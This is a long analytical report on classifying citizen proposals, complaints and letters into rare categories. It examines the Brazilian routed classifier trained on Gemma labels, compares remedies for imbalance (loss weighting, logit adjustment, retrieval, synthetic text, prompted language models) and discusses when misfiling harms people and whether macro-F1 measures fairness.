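The routed classifiers had by far the highest scores offline but the lowest in simulated use. In the offline test, each was tested only on proposals from its own categories. The large-category classifier chose among 11 labels for 1,524 proposals, and the small-category one chose among 24 labels for 467. The other versions had to choose among all 35 labels. In effect, the offline test assumed perfect routing. If routing had also been perfect in use, the pair would have labelled about 77% of proposals correctly.

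In simulated use, Ferreira and Rocha found that the large-category classifier was overconfident and kept proposals that belonged to small categories instead of passing them on. It had been trained only on proposals from the 11 large categories and had no "none of these" option, so its probabilities for those 11 always added up to 100%. A proposal from one of the other 24 categories could therefore get a high probability for one of the 11 just because the other ten fitted even worse.

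Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, though. Offline, the large-category classifier labelled about 1,173 of its 1,524 proposals correctly. If it had passed none of the test proposals on, it would still have got those 1,173 right, or 59% of the total, but the pair's accuracy was only 53%. The system must therefore also have replaced some of the large-category classifier's correct labels with wrong ones from the other classifier. The remaining set-ups also lost accuracy between the two tests, but by less than two percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap.

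Response times also suggest that the router sent many common proposals to the second classifier. The routed version took 1,090 milliseconds on average, against 725 for a single classifier. If a second pass takes as long as a first, about half the proposals went through both classifiers, although only 23% belonged to small categories. Ferreira and Rocha suggest calibrating the confidence threshold or training a separate model to do the routing. Only making the large-category classifier less confident would send even more common proposals to the small-category classifier, which can't label them.

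### What counted as a correct answer

An accuracy of 0.667 means the classifier assigned the same category as Gemma to two-thirds of the test proposals. Whether that is good depends on how often Gemma's labels were correct.

The three experts blindly audited 200 proposals that the team drew from the test data, stratified by category. Gemma's label matched the experts' majority label on 80 of the 159 proposals that had one, or 50.3%, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 58%. Ferreira and Rocha warn that this figure may overstate the model's performance because it leaves out the other 41 proposals, which were probably harder.

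The experts' labels also have problems. Two of the experts agreed closely (kappa 0.81), but the third agreed much less with each of them (0.34 and 0.32). Most of the 159 majority labels must therefore be ones that the same two people shared. Ferreira and Rocha also report a kappa of 0.65 for all three experts together, which is hard to reconcile with the pairwise figures because it should be close to their average of 0.49.

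Some of the mismatches may not be errors. The former director told Ferreira and colleagues that "almost every proposal involves several policies", and a software engineer said that a proposal could belong to three or four categories. If a proposal asks for a clinic in a rural school, Gemma might label it health and the experts education, and both would be defensible. The audit doesn't separate cases like this from mistakes.

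It is also unclear what the 50.3% implies for all 10,186 proposals, because "stratified by category" can mean two things. If the team sampled each category in proportion to its size, 50.3% is a fair estimate for the whole collection, apart from the excluded proposals, but the three smallest categories together would contribute about half a proposal to the sample. If the team instead drew about five or six proposals from each category, rare categories are heavily overrepresented, and the figure needs reweighting to describe the whole collection.

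Reweighting by category size could change the match rate noticeably. Suppose Gemma matches the experts on 60% of proposals in the 11 large categories and 45% in the 24 small ones. A sample with equal numbers from each category would give a match rate of about 50%, but the rate across all proposals would be about 56%. If the two rates were 40% and 55% instead, the equal sample would still give about 50%, but the rate across all proposals would be about 44%.

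Neither design gives a reliable estimate for any single rare category. With three matches among six proposals, the 95% interval for the match rate runs from 0.19 to 0.81. The team also drew the sample by the labels Gemma had assigned, which suits checking precision, for example how many of the proposals Gemma filed under sanitation belong there. It is much worse for finding the sanitation proposals Gemma filed elsewhere, because these are scattered through the large categories and a sample of 200 will contain few of them.

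That gap matters especially for rare categories. Suppose the test data contain four proposals on a rare subject and Gemma labelled only two of them as such. Because Gemma's labels are the reference, a classifier that finds just those two gets a recall of 1.0 despite missing half of the subject's proposals. If it also correctly identifies a third, that counts as a false positive. A classifier trained on Gemma's labels is likely to repeat Gemma's omissions, and macro-F1 can't reveal omissions that the reference labels share.

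The long tail also depends partly on these labels. The 234-to-1 ratio is based on how often Gemma chose each category, so some categories may look rare because Gemma seldom recognised them.

The published figures put only loose limits on how often the classifier agrees with the experts. If it matches Gemma on 66.7% of proposals and Gemma matches the experts on 50.3%, the classifier could match the experts on anywhere from 17% to 84%. The low end would occur if it copied nearly all of Gemma's errors and few of its correct labels, and the high end if it copied every correct label and corrected Gemma wherever the two differed. A direct check would be easy because the 159 proposals the experts labelled came from the test data. The team could run all four versions of the classifier on them and compare the results with the experts' labels. The margin of error would be about eight percentage points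 either side, which is wide but much narrower than the current range.

### What a gain of 0.014 could hide

Ferreira and Rocha recommend the version with synthetic examples as the default, since it had the highest macro-F1 and accuracy in simulated use and was as fast as the version with no correction. Its macro-F1 was 0.014 higher. Multiplied by 35 categories, this means that the changes in the categories' F1 scores add up to about 0.49. Many different patterns give that sum:

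| What happened to the categories | Total change in F1 |
|---|---|
| All 35 gained 0.014 | +0.49 |
| One rare category rose from 0 to 0.49 and the rest stayed the same | +0.49 |
| Eleven middle-sized categories gained 0.09 each, and the ten rarest lost 0.05 each | +0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49 |

In the last case, synthetic examples would have harmed the categories they were meant to help, but macro-F1 would still have gone up. Ferreira and Rocha calculated scores for every category but published only the averages, so readers can't tell which of these patterns is closest to what happened.

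In simulated use, accuracy rose by 0.0055, which is 11 proposals out of 2,000, so the largest categories probably changed little. In the offline test, accuracy fell slightly while macro-F1 rose by 0.015. Both results suggest that the gains came from smaller categories, but they don't show which ones gained or whether others lost.

The gain could also be due to chance. If a category has two test proposals and the classifier finds one instead of neither, with no false alarms, the category's F1 rises from 0 to 0.67. That alone raises macro-F1 by 0.019, more than the whole reported gain. Accuracy can also vary by chance. If only one of the two versions was right on each of 100 proposals, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10 in their numbers of correct answers.

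Repeating the test ten times probably didn't measure the uncertainty of macro-F1. The four average accuracies correspond to exactly 1,333, 1,322, 1,216 and 1,067 correct proposals out of 2,000. Averages of ten differing results would usually fall between whole numbers, and all four would land on whole numbers by chance only about once in 600 times. Most likely, each version gave the same answers in all ten runs, because the classifier and the test proposals never changed. In that case, the runs measured only how much response times varied.

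Another reason for caution about the synthetic examples is that Gemma both wrote them and assigned the test labels. A synthetic proposal about sanitation reflects what Gemma associates with sanitation, so training on it may teach the classifier to imitate Gemma more closely. That would raise its test score whether or not an expert would agree with its classifications.

In 2026, Ferreira and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, gave a less favourable account. They wrote that synthetic examples had brought "no relevant gain", and found that nobody had set a minimum score for the classifier. The software engineer said that domain experts who looked at a sample of its output judged it "still very far off", and that quoting the F1 didn't help people on the government side understand the result.

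Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that the classifier was ever used on the live platform. A state-owned company runs the platform's servers and database, and the team lacked the credentials to write labels there. Any effect the classifier had on rare categories was on test data, and there is no record of it misdirecting a citizen's proposal.

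## Do the usual remedies help rare categories or only the average?

Brazil's developers published only averages for the remedies they tried. Other teams have tried those remedies and several more, and some published results for single categories or for groups of similarly sized categories.

Some remedies make a classifier choose rare categories more readily, so it finds more of the rare messages but misfiles more of the common ones. Developers can do this by copying rare messages, weighting the loss, lowering a threshold or adjusting the scores. Other remedies, such as retrieved examples, synthetic text and large language models, are meant to supply information that the training messages lack.

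### Copies, weights and thresholds

Oversampling copies rare training messages, and undersampling deletes common ones. Henning and colleagues cite several comparisons on text in which oversampling did better than undersampling. But copies add no new wording. Brazil's smallest category had seven training proposals. With 234 copies of each, it would be as large as the biggest category but still contain only seven descriptions of the subject, which a neural network can memorise. Copying also works badly when a message can have several labels. If a tenant's message is about both harassment and repairs, every copy adds another example of repairs too.

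Loss weighting multiplies the loss from each rare message instead of changing the data. A weight of 234 has the same effect on the total loss as 234 copies of the message. Focal loss, which Henning and colleagues also describe, shrinks the loss from messages that the classifier already gets right with confidence, regardless of category size, so difficult messages have more influence.

A developer can also lower the classifier's threshold after training. If the developer flags messages at a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, they accept up to nine false alarms, rather than one, for each additional urgent message caught.

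### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment extends this idea to many categories at once. Before a classifier calculates probabilities, it gives each category a raw score, called a logit. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), an entry in a contest where species had between 5 and 6,472 training pictures, uses this rule:

adjusted score = score − τ × log(prevalence)

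The classifier then chooses the category with the highest adjusted score. The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the scores of rare categories most. The developer chooses τ (tau), and a value of 0 leaves the scores unchanged.

*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) uses Bayes' rule to justify τ = 1. Subtracting the log prevalence cancels the advantage a category gets from its size, so the score reflects only how typical the message is of each category. According to *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024), this maximizes macro recall, and τ sets the balance between macro recall and accuracy.

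The earlier example had 23,400 common messages and 100 rare ones, with a telltale phrase in 234 of the common messages and 20 of the rare ones. For a message with the phrase, the classifier gives the common category a probability of 0.921 and the rare one 0.079. The natural logarithms are −0.08 and −2.54, so it picks the common category. The log prevalences of the two categories are about −0.004 and −5.46. With τ = 1, subtracting these gives adjusted scores of −0.08 and 2.92, so the classifier picks the rare category instead.

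| | No adjustment | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare messages found | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Common messages misfiled | 0 of 23,400 | 234 of 23,400 |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Macro recall | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Macro-F1 rises, but only 8% of the messages now filed under the rare category belong there. Whether that is an improvement depends on what staff do with the 234 misfiled messages.

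τ sets how many misfiled common messages the classifier accepts for each further rare message it finds. In this example, the limit is 234^τ, which is 234 when τ is 1 and about 15 when τ is 0.5. The decision flips at τ = 0.45, where the limit reaches the 11.7 to 1 odds against the rare category. An office that considers a missed rare message 50 times as bad as a misfiled common one should set τ to log 50 / log 234, or about 0.72. Developers usually try several values instead and keep the one with the best average score.

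If τ is too large, above about 1.04 in the example, the classifier puts all 23,500 messages in the rare category, whether or not they contain the phrase.

The prevalence in the formula can also be wrong. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a network's bias towards common categories may differ from the training counts, and that developers should estimate it from the network's predictions. The mix of messages can change after training too, as when credit reporting went from 44% to 88% of the CFPB's complaints. A developer can then subtract the log of the old prevalence and add the log of the new one.

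Some developers build the adjustment into training instead. They add τ × log(prevalence) to each category's score while the network learns and remove it afterwards. The term lowers the scores of rare categories the most, so the network has to learn higher raw scores for them to compensate.

### Weighting 113 categories of complaint

*When Better Means Worse*, a page from a spring 2026 course at Central European University in Vienna, describes training the same model twice on 58,000 consumer complaints in 113 categories, changing only the loss weights. The largest category had about 13,000 training examples and the smallest had four.

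| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Categories with an F1 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 55.4% | 0.199 | 49 |
| Weighted | 50.2% | 0.216 | 39 |

For every 1,000 complaints, the weighted version classified 52 fewer correctly. It even fell below logistic regression on word counts, which reached 54.2%.

Macro-F1 rose by 0.017, so the changes across the 113 categories add up to about 1.9. The ten categories that rose from zero mostly reached an F1 between 0.1 and 0.3, which together adds between 1 and 3. The gains and losses in the other 103 categories therefore roughly cancelled out. A chart of the scores supports this, showing that the large categories, most of which had an F1 between 0.5 and 0.7, lost a few points each.

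The remedy helped some rare categories, and macro-F1 understated both the gains and the losses. The gains were modest. At an F1 of 0.2, the classifier still misses most complaints in a category, or most of the complaints it puts there belong elsewhere. Thirty-nine categories stayed at zero. Some of the ten gains may each come from a single lucky prediction, because the smallest categories have so few test complaints.

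The weights were mild, with the rarest category counting only 3.6 times as much as the most common. The author's rule was to weight categories by the inverse square root of their size. For categories of 13,000 and four examples, that would give a ratio of about 57, so the author must have capped or smoothed the weights.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) used much heavier class weights. It trained ModernBERT, a general-purpose model, to sort descriptions of terrorist attacks into nine types, and weighted each hijacking (613 training examples) 136 times as heavily as each bombing (83,710). F1 was 0.95 for bombings but only 0.37 for hijackings, 0.31 for unarmed assaults and 0.24 for sieges with hostages. The paper concludes that weighting can't overcome a shortage of examples, but its experiment can't show that because it didn't include an unweighted model for comparison. ConfliBERT,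 which was pretrained on texts about conflict, reached 0.70 for hijackings, so 613 examples were enough for a model with more relevant pretraining to do much better.

The weighting also may not have worked as intended. At the weight the paper used, the classifier should have flagged any attack with more than about a 0.4% chance of being a hijacking, which would normally produce high recall and many false alarms. But it found only 26% of the events in the three rarest categories.

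The paper suggests that new thresholds might recover some of them, citing the classifier's AUC of 0.63 for hijackings. AUC is the chance that a real hijacking gets a higher score than some other attack, and 0.5 is guessing. But the published AUCs are consistent with ones calculated from the final yes-or-no labels. If so, the AUCs for the three rarest categories imply a combined recall of about 26% and precision of about 37%, which match the figures the paper reports separately. An AUC calculated this way describes only one threshold, so it can't show whether a different one would work better.

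### Which categories pay

Results worsened for the large categories in the complaints experiment, but a patent experiment went better. In *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification*, Emer, Lippi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 50,250 US patents with about two technology labels each. For each patent, the right answer for nearly every category is "no", so they combined moderate oversampling with asymmetric loss, which shrinks the loss from easy "no" answers more than from "yes" answers. On 10,000 later patents, macro-F1 rose from 0.208 to 0.410 and micro-F1 from 0.592 to 0.616, so common categories did not have to get worse overall.

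The size of the gain is uncertain. On the validation data, the same two methods scored 0.478 and 0.543 in macro-F1, a gain less than a third as large. The two versions were also given texts of different lengths. Doubling the oversampling strength lowered both macro-F1 and micro-F1, leaving micro-F1 lower than with no correction. Because these scores are averages, they can't show whether every rare category gained or only a minority gained a lot.

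Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026), in *AutoTail-BSFGM*, came closer to answering this by grouping categories by size. They combined two mild prevalence corrections with a technique that makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input, and trained the classifier to sort Chinese scientific paper titles into 13 fields. The table gives results for 800 titles held out until the end. They trained each version three times, so each title counts three times.

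| Size of field | Correct without the method | Correct with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 139 of 189 | 143 of 189 | +4 |
| Middle | 347 of 462 | 337 of 462 | −10 |
| Large | 1,494 of 1,749 | 1,498 of 1,749 | +4 |

Macro-F1 rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.760, and macro recall rose from 0.745 to 0.757. These averages don't show that the middle-sized fields got worse. The middle-sized fields also got worse on the validation titles, where the small fields gained six percentage points. On the 800 titles, the small fields' gain amounts to little more than one title per run.

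The results were different on a second task, sorting abstracts into 67 disciplines. Small and middle-sized disciplines both gained about one point, and large ones lost 0.3. Training took 1.6 to 2 times as long in both tasks. Xiang and colleagues did not test the three parts of the method separately, so it is unclear how much of either result comes from correcting for prevalence.

### Training for the worst category

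Du and Wu, who found that average accuracy hides very low recall in individual categories, also proposed a remedy. They retrain only the last layer of a trained network, using a new loss. For each category, they average the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these averages. Raising one category's average from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss as much as raising another's from 0.4 to 0.8, so training gives the most weight to the categories that are doing worst. Minimising this loss in effect maximises the geometric mean of the categories' recalls. As an optional last step, Du and Wu average the old and new classifiers' probabilities.

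They applied this to the strongest existing method on each of three collections of pictures:

| Collection | Macro recall before | After | Lowest recall before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 categories | 51.2% | 49.8% | 5% | 15% |
| 365 categories | 40.5% | 40.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 1,000 categories | 58.5% | 57.2% | 0% | 2% |

The first result is a good trade-off if the worst category matters, since the lowest recall rose ten points while macro recall fell 1.4. The last is hard to judge because its test set has 50 pictures per category, so 2% is a single picture. The category with the lowest recall may also have changed after the remedy, so these figures don't show what happened to the one that was originally worst.

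The loss would probably be larger on an office's mail. Du and Wu tested the method only on pictures, with the same number of test pictures in each category, so a drop in recall for a common category counted no more than a drop for a rare one. In their charts, the categories that lost recall were those that had done well before, and in long-tailed mail these are often the ones with the most messages. The method needs only a network with a replaceable last layer, so developers could try it on text.

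### Similar examples, synthetic text and specialists

Retrieval finds training messages similar to the new one and gives the classifier both. Mao (2025), in *Exploring Selective Retrieval-Augmentation for Long-Tail Legal Text Classification*, tried this on contract clauses in 100 categories, attaching the most similar training clause to each clause from the 65 smallest categories. Macro-F1 rose from 0.827 to 0.887. Among the rarest categories it rose from 0.759 to 0.808, and one category went from 0.34 to 0.76.

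These strong results come from a method that could not work in practice, because Mao used the test clauses' true labels to decide which ones should get an extra clause. Whether a clause had an attachment therefore revealed whether it belonged to one of the 65 small categories or one of the 35 large ones. This hint probably explains much of the gain, since the largest categories improved from 0.904 to 0.948 even though their clauses mostly got no attachment. When every clause got one, which removes the hint, macro-F1 fell to 0.816, slightly worse than with no retrieval. Mao acknowledges that the design is unrealistic and presents it as a proof of concept.

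Emer and colleagues tested retrieval without that flaw. They gave a language model a patent to classify along with a few labelled patents as examples. On a validation sample, macro-F1 was 0.158 with the same examples every time, 0.246 with examples chosen for their similarity to the new patent, and 0.310 with both kinds. Retrieval seems to help here, but these scores are also averages, so they don't show whether the rare categories improved.

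Of the usual remedies, synthetic text has the weakest evidence of helping rare categories. Verkijk and Vossen (2026), in *ROBE*, labelled words by event type in the archives of the Dutch East India Company. The most common type had 794 labelled words in the training data and the rarest had one. In a trial, they had GPT-4o write 375 sentences in early modern Dutch about transport and travel, which are among the more common types. Training with these sentences raised precision over all types from 0.29 to 0.42, but recall slipped from 0.20 to 0.19, and recall for travel fell from 0.59 to 0.49. They suspect that the sentences contain unlabelled mentions of other events, which would train the classifier to ignore those events. Nobody has yet tried the method on the rare types.

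Their main proposal was a set of eight specialist classifiers, each trained on event types of similar frequency or meaning. When two specialists disagree, the one trained on rarer types takes precedence. Brazil's routed design instead applied the large-category classifier first. Each specialist can also label a word as none of its types, which Brazil's classifiers could not do.

Adding a general classifier as a ninth member raised F1 for a group of violent events, such as attacks and enslavement, from 0.07 to 0.18. Recall rose from 0.04 to 0.12, or from about three of 73 words to nine. F1 for travel, a common type, did not fall. The test pages contained too few cases of the rarest types to tell whether the change helped them. Only one of these types had more than five test words, and its F1 rose from 0 to 0.15 based on two predictions.

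### Asking a large language model

A large language model can sort messages into categories when given only instructions and the category names. Since it never trains on the office's labelled messages, their imbalance can't bias it. If imbalance were the whole problem, the model would do as well on rare categories as on common ones.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* tested this on 2,000 attack descriptions. The main text describes the prompt as containing no examples, but the published prompt contains five. These are the F1 scores for seven of the nine types:

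| Attack type | ConfliBERT (trained) | ModernBERT (trained, weighted) | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Armed assault | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
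| Siege with hostages | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hijacking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1, all nine types | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Gemini averaged 0.55 on the three rarest types, against 0.21 for the weighted ModernBERT classifier and 0.52 for ConfliBERT, but it scored only 0.07 on "unknown". The three rarest types together have about 40 events in the sample and "unknown" has about 200, so the errors moved from a few small categories into a much larger one. Gemini is slightly ahead of ModernBERT on macro-F1 but well behind on micro-F1 (0.73 against 0.80).

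Gemini's lead over ConfliBERT on hijackings may come from a single event. The sample has eight hijackings, and Gemini's F1 of 0.77 means that it found five of them with no false alarms. Finding four with no false alarms would give 0.67, which is ConfliBERT's score.

The failure on "unknown" makes sense because the category's name doesn't convey which vague reports the people who built the database habitually put there. A model can apply "hijacking" without training because the word means roughly the same to everyone.

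von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, found the same weakness in German. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo to sort 5,072 answers to the question of why people take part in a survey panel. Human coders had used 22 categories and agreed closely. All three models scored about 0.9 on the three most common reasons (the payment, interest and fun). They also did very well on anonymity, routine and the wish to give an opinion. On "no reason", "other" and "other survey characteristics", their scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.3. "No reason" and "other" were the fourth and fifth most common categories, so again the worst failures were outside the tail. Answers such as "???" belonged under "no reason", but GPT-4o gave no category at all for more than 60% of the answers there.

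Among the remaining categories, the rarer ones tended to score lower, as they do with trained classifiers. Imbalance in the survey data can't have caused this, because the models hadn't trained on it. Rare reasons may be harder to recognise, but F1 also falls as a category becomes rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. A prompt can remove this effect only if it makes false alarms much rarer.

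Labelled examples helped far more than instructions did. One example per category brought GPT-4o's macro-F1 to 0.71. Fine-tuning (further training) on 4,048 labelled answers raised it to 0.87, mostly by improving results on the catch-all categories. But this brings back the need for labelled data, which is scarce for rare categories. An older kind of classifier, trained on the same survey, had a median F1 across categories of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for the best prompted model.

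Language models needed examples in other tests too. In *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance* (2026), Llama 3 labelled events in text with a macro-F1 of 0.24 without examples and 0.54 with them, but it sometimes invented event types that weren't on the list. On patents, Emer and colleagues' best prompted model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a higher macro-F1 than the trained classifier without corrections (0.32 against 0.21) but a lower micro-F1 (0.53 against 0.59). The classifier with asymmetric loss and oversampling beat Qwen3.5-9B on both measures. In the hydropower comparison, too, the language model led only on categories with five or fewer training examples. On the Dutch archives, GPT-5.1 did poorly overall and somewhat better on violent events, but its scores there changed from run to run.

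Emer and colleagues also found that no method did well on one section of the patent classification system, which covers technologies that cut across other fields, including those that address climate change. Micro-F1 in that section was 0.44 for the best trained classifier and 0.39 for the fine-tuned language model, compared with about 0.6 overall for both. Categories with more varied patents had lower F1 scores even after Emer and colleagues adjusted for the number of examples.

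Prompting removes one cause of the long tail but not others. Rare categories with self-explanatory names often improve, while errors are concentrated in catch-all and broad categories, or wherever the correct label depends on local convention. The best models available in late 2026 would probably do better on rare categories than the smaller or older ones in these tests. But even a much stronger model can't work out an office's private conventions from a list of category names, though it could learn them from written definitions and examples.

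### Evidence for each remedy

| Remedy | Evidence about individual rare categories |
|---|---|
| Loss weighting | A count of categories at zero, 49 before and 39 after, in *When Better Means Worse* |
| Oversampling with asymmetric loss | None; averages only, from Emer and colleagues |
| Logit adjustment | Groups of categories by size, mixed with another technique, from Xiang and colleagues |
| Lower thresholds | One case of damage, the "Platypus" term that a system assigned to a third of medical papers |
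| Training for the worst category | The lowest recall, for pictures only, from Du and Wu |
| Retrieval | Several single categories, but with true labels used in the test, from Mao |
| Synthetic text | None; averages only in Brazil, and a trial on common types by Verkijk and Vossen |
| Specialist classifiers | One group of violent events with 73 test words, from Verkijk and Vossen |
| Prompted language models | A score for every category, from *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* and von der Heyde and colleagues |

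Only prompting has a full set of per-category scores, and the rarest type in the attack data had eight test events. Developers could publish the same scores for the other remedies with almost no extra work, because calculating macro-F1 with and without a remedy already produces each category's score for both versions.

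## When does misfiling a rare message harm someone?

Per-category scores show which rare categories a classifier fails on, but not whether the failures matter to anyone, because a category's size reveals little about how serious its messages are or who wrote them.

### Rarity, seriousness and disadvantage

Discussions of long-tailed data often confuse rarity with seriousness and disadvantage. A matter is serious if mishandling it could endanger someone or make them lose their home or income. A group is disadvantaged if its members have more trouble than others getting help, for example because they are poor or ill. The housing association's harassment category is both rare and serious, so it makes rarity seem a better guide to seriousness than it is.

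Rare categories can be fairly trivial. Central Java's platform received only 248 complaints about tourism and culture, and probably few of them were urgent. Its largest category, infrastructure, presumably includes complaints about unsafe bridges. Seriousness also varies within a category. The housing association's repairs category covers gas leaks and dripping taps, and both count equally towards its recall of 0.95.

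Mishandling even a routine message can have grave consequences. "Change of address" is one of the everyday themes that DWP's letter scanner assigns. Benefits and Work's *DWP call back failures lead to claimant deaths* reports on an internal DWP paper obtained by the Disability News Service. According to the paper, nine of DWP's internal reviews of serious cases, which usually follow a claimant's death, involved a change of address that staff had not acted on. A claimant whose new address isn't on file may never see a letter about an appointment or a stopped payment. The nine reviews can't show how often this mistake leads to harm, because DWP only reviews cases in which something has already gone badly wrong.

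Disadvantaged people often write about common matters too. DWP's *Learning and improving from serious cases 2021/22* describes a claimant with no internet access who couldn't get into their online account. Staff booked telephone appointments after the claimant's number had been disconnected, suspended payments, and didn't lift the suspension when they should have. DWP still owed the claimant money when the claimant died. Appointments and account access are routine matters for a benefits office, so a remedy for rare categories would not have helped this person.

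### What happens to a misfiled message

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) receives thousands of tips a year about pollution. Majumder, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Not Your Typical Government Tipline*, tested a system that sorts these tips with two language models. The first discards tips unrelated to the EPA. The second sends the rest to the Civil Division or to the Criminal Division, which handles serious and intentional violations. Officers in each division then read the tips they receive.

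If the second model errs, an officer in the wrong division has to forward the tip, which delays it. An error by the first model is worse because nobody reads the tip. Majumder and colleagues estimate that in a typical year the system would send about 200 criminal tips to the Civil Division and discard about 10 criminal tips and 92 civil ones.

They also read the 159 relevant tips that the first model had wrongly discarded in their tests. Thirteen were criminal matters, including whistleblower complaints and corruption cases. Of the 146 civil tips, only 12 looked actionable. Most of the others were conspiracy theories (such as the belief that aircraft trails are secret chemical sprays), incoherent messages or complaints outside the EPA's powers. Recall gives all 159 tips equal weight, but they judged only about one in six to be a loss that mattered. They may have been generous to the system,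 since they had built it and were overruling the EPA officers who had labelled the tips as relevant.

A message in the wrong office does little damage if someone there forwards it promptly, but staff don't always do so. In one case that DWP reviewed, staff took no action when a pensioner's post came back undelivered, and failed to save documents as instructed. In another, they didn't transfer a caller to the correct team. DWP completed 57 such reviews in 2021/22 and found something to improve in 53 of them. People made these mistakes, not classifiers, and the reviews weren't meant to establish whether a mistake caused the harm, but they do show that offices can't be relied on to correct routing mistakes.

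A message can also reach the right office but lose its priority. Suppose staff read flagged letters the next day and all others after two weeks. A letter that should have been flagged but wasn't is then read 13 days late. That delay hardly matters for a request for an old statement, but it could be fatal for a letter about suicide.

A correct flag doesn't guarantee help either, and better recall won't protect anyone if staff ignore the flags. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Tamara Logan Prevention of future deaths report* (2026), a coroner found that DWP had recognised Logan's vulnerabilities and flagged her paperwork, but had still sent a standard letter "with no attempt to reduce the risk". In the Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants* (2026), Daphne Hall of the National Association of Welfare Rights Advisers told MPs she had seen cases in which staff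 took no notice of a vulnerability marker on a claimant's record.

Finally, misfiled messages can harm people who never wrote in, by distorting the statistics that guide policy. The housing association's classifier filed three messages under harassment when there were actually five. If managers use that count to decide whether to hire a harassment officer, the error affects every harassed tenant.

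For statistics, though, errors can cancel out. The EPA's models would send 1,132 tips a year to the Criminal Division, close to the true number of 1,006. But 336 of the 1,132 don't belong there, and 210 criminal tips are missing. The total would be fairly accurate for an official who only wanted to know how much environmental crime the public reports, even though one in five people who reported a crime would have their tip misrouted or discarded.

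### Allocative and representational harm

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, distinguished allocative from representational harm in *The Problem With Bias* (2017), written with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. The distinction helps to sort these cases. In a keynote that year, reported by Gizmodo, she defined an allocative harm as one where a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", such as a mortgage. Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group defined by, for example, race, class or gender. According to a summary by Packt Hub, a technology publisher, allocative harm is immediate and easy to count, while representational harm works slowly through attitudes and beliefs and is much harder to track.

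Delay, misrouting and lost priority are allocative harms because the sender loses the attention of someone who can help. An office can count these harms message by message.

When misfiling leaves a concern out of the statistics, the type of harm is harder to classify. The harm is allocative if budgets depend on the counts. It is representational only if the undercount also affects how people see a group, for instance if officials conclude from low counts that a poor district has few problems. An undercount of tourism complaints would not be a representational harm. Category names can do representational harm without any misfiling. A category called "nuisance callers" would encourage staff to see the people in it as nuisances, even if the classifier were always right.

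### Is macro-F1 a fairness measure?

Ferreira and Rocha call macro-F1 a "fairness-oriented metric" because a classifier's good results on large categories can't mask poor results on rare ones. They later concede that their observations about fairness rest on performance metrics "rather than social or ethical evaluations of impact". They didn't examine how a wrong category would affect the person who wrote the proposal.

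There is still a good case for weighting all categories equally. A public body usually has duties on each subject, however few people write about it. A classifier that never finds proposals on a rare subject is useless to the ministry responsible for that subject, and analysts on the Brazilian project insisted on keeping the rare categories for a similar reason.

Equal weights also keep priorities from depending on message volume. Credit reporting dominates the CFPB's complaints, partly because of duplicate and spurious filings. If the bureau judged a classifier by accuracy, whoever sent the most complaints would have the most influence on its score. Failures in a large category are also likely to be discovered because many people complain about them, but a classifier could miss every message in a tiny category for years before anyone noticed.

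The main objection is that fair treatment is owed to people, not categories. In macro recall, the simplest case, each of the housing association's three categories contributes a third of the score. Each of the 80 repairs messages therefore contributes 1/240, and each of the five harassment messages contributes 1/15, which is 16 times as much. A tenant's message counts for more only because fewer other tenants wrote about the same subject. In Brazil, a proposal in the smallest category would count 234 times as much as one in the largest.

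These weights can harm people. In the Vienna experiment with 113 categories of consumer complaint, weighting the loss raised macro-F1 by 0.017 but led the classifier to misfile 52 more of every 1,000 complaints. Whether that was fair depends on what the people who sent those 52 complaints lost and what the people in the rare categories gained, which macro-F1 doesn't measure.

The objection doesn't justify using accuracy instead, however. Accuracy weights all messages equally, although a tenant who is being threatened needs a quick answer more than one with a dripping tap. Macro recall is closer to the right weighting for the association because its rare category happens to be the serious one. If the rare category were requests to hire the community hall, macro recall would be further from the right weighting than accuracy.

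A second objection is that whoever draws up the category list decides how much each tenant's message counts. Suppose the association splits harassment into harassment by neighbours (three messages) and by staff (two). With four categories instead of three, the weight of those five messages in macro recall rises from a third to a half, and the weight of the 80 repairs messages falls from a third to a quarter, although nothing has changed for any tenant.

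People whose problem has no category fare worse, because they have no weight in the score. Imogen Richmond-Bishop, quoted in Amnesty International's criticism of DWP's technology, says that a benefit claim often depends more on "fitting into rigid digital categories" than on whether the person is eligible. She was talking about claims rather than letters, but the same worry applies to any fixed list of categories. If a letter describes a danger outside the eight themes of DWP's scanner and the scanner doesn't flag it, no theme's recall falls.

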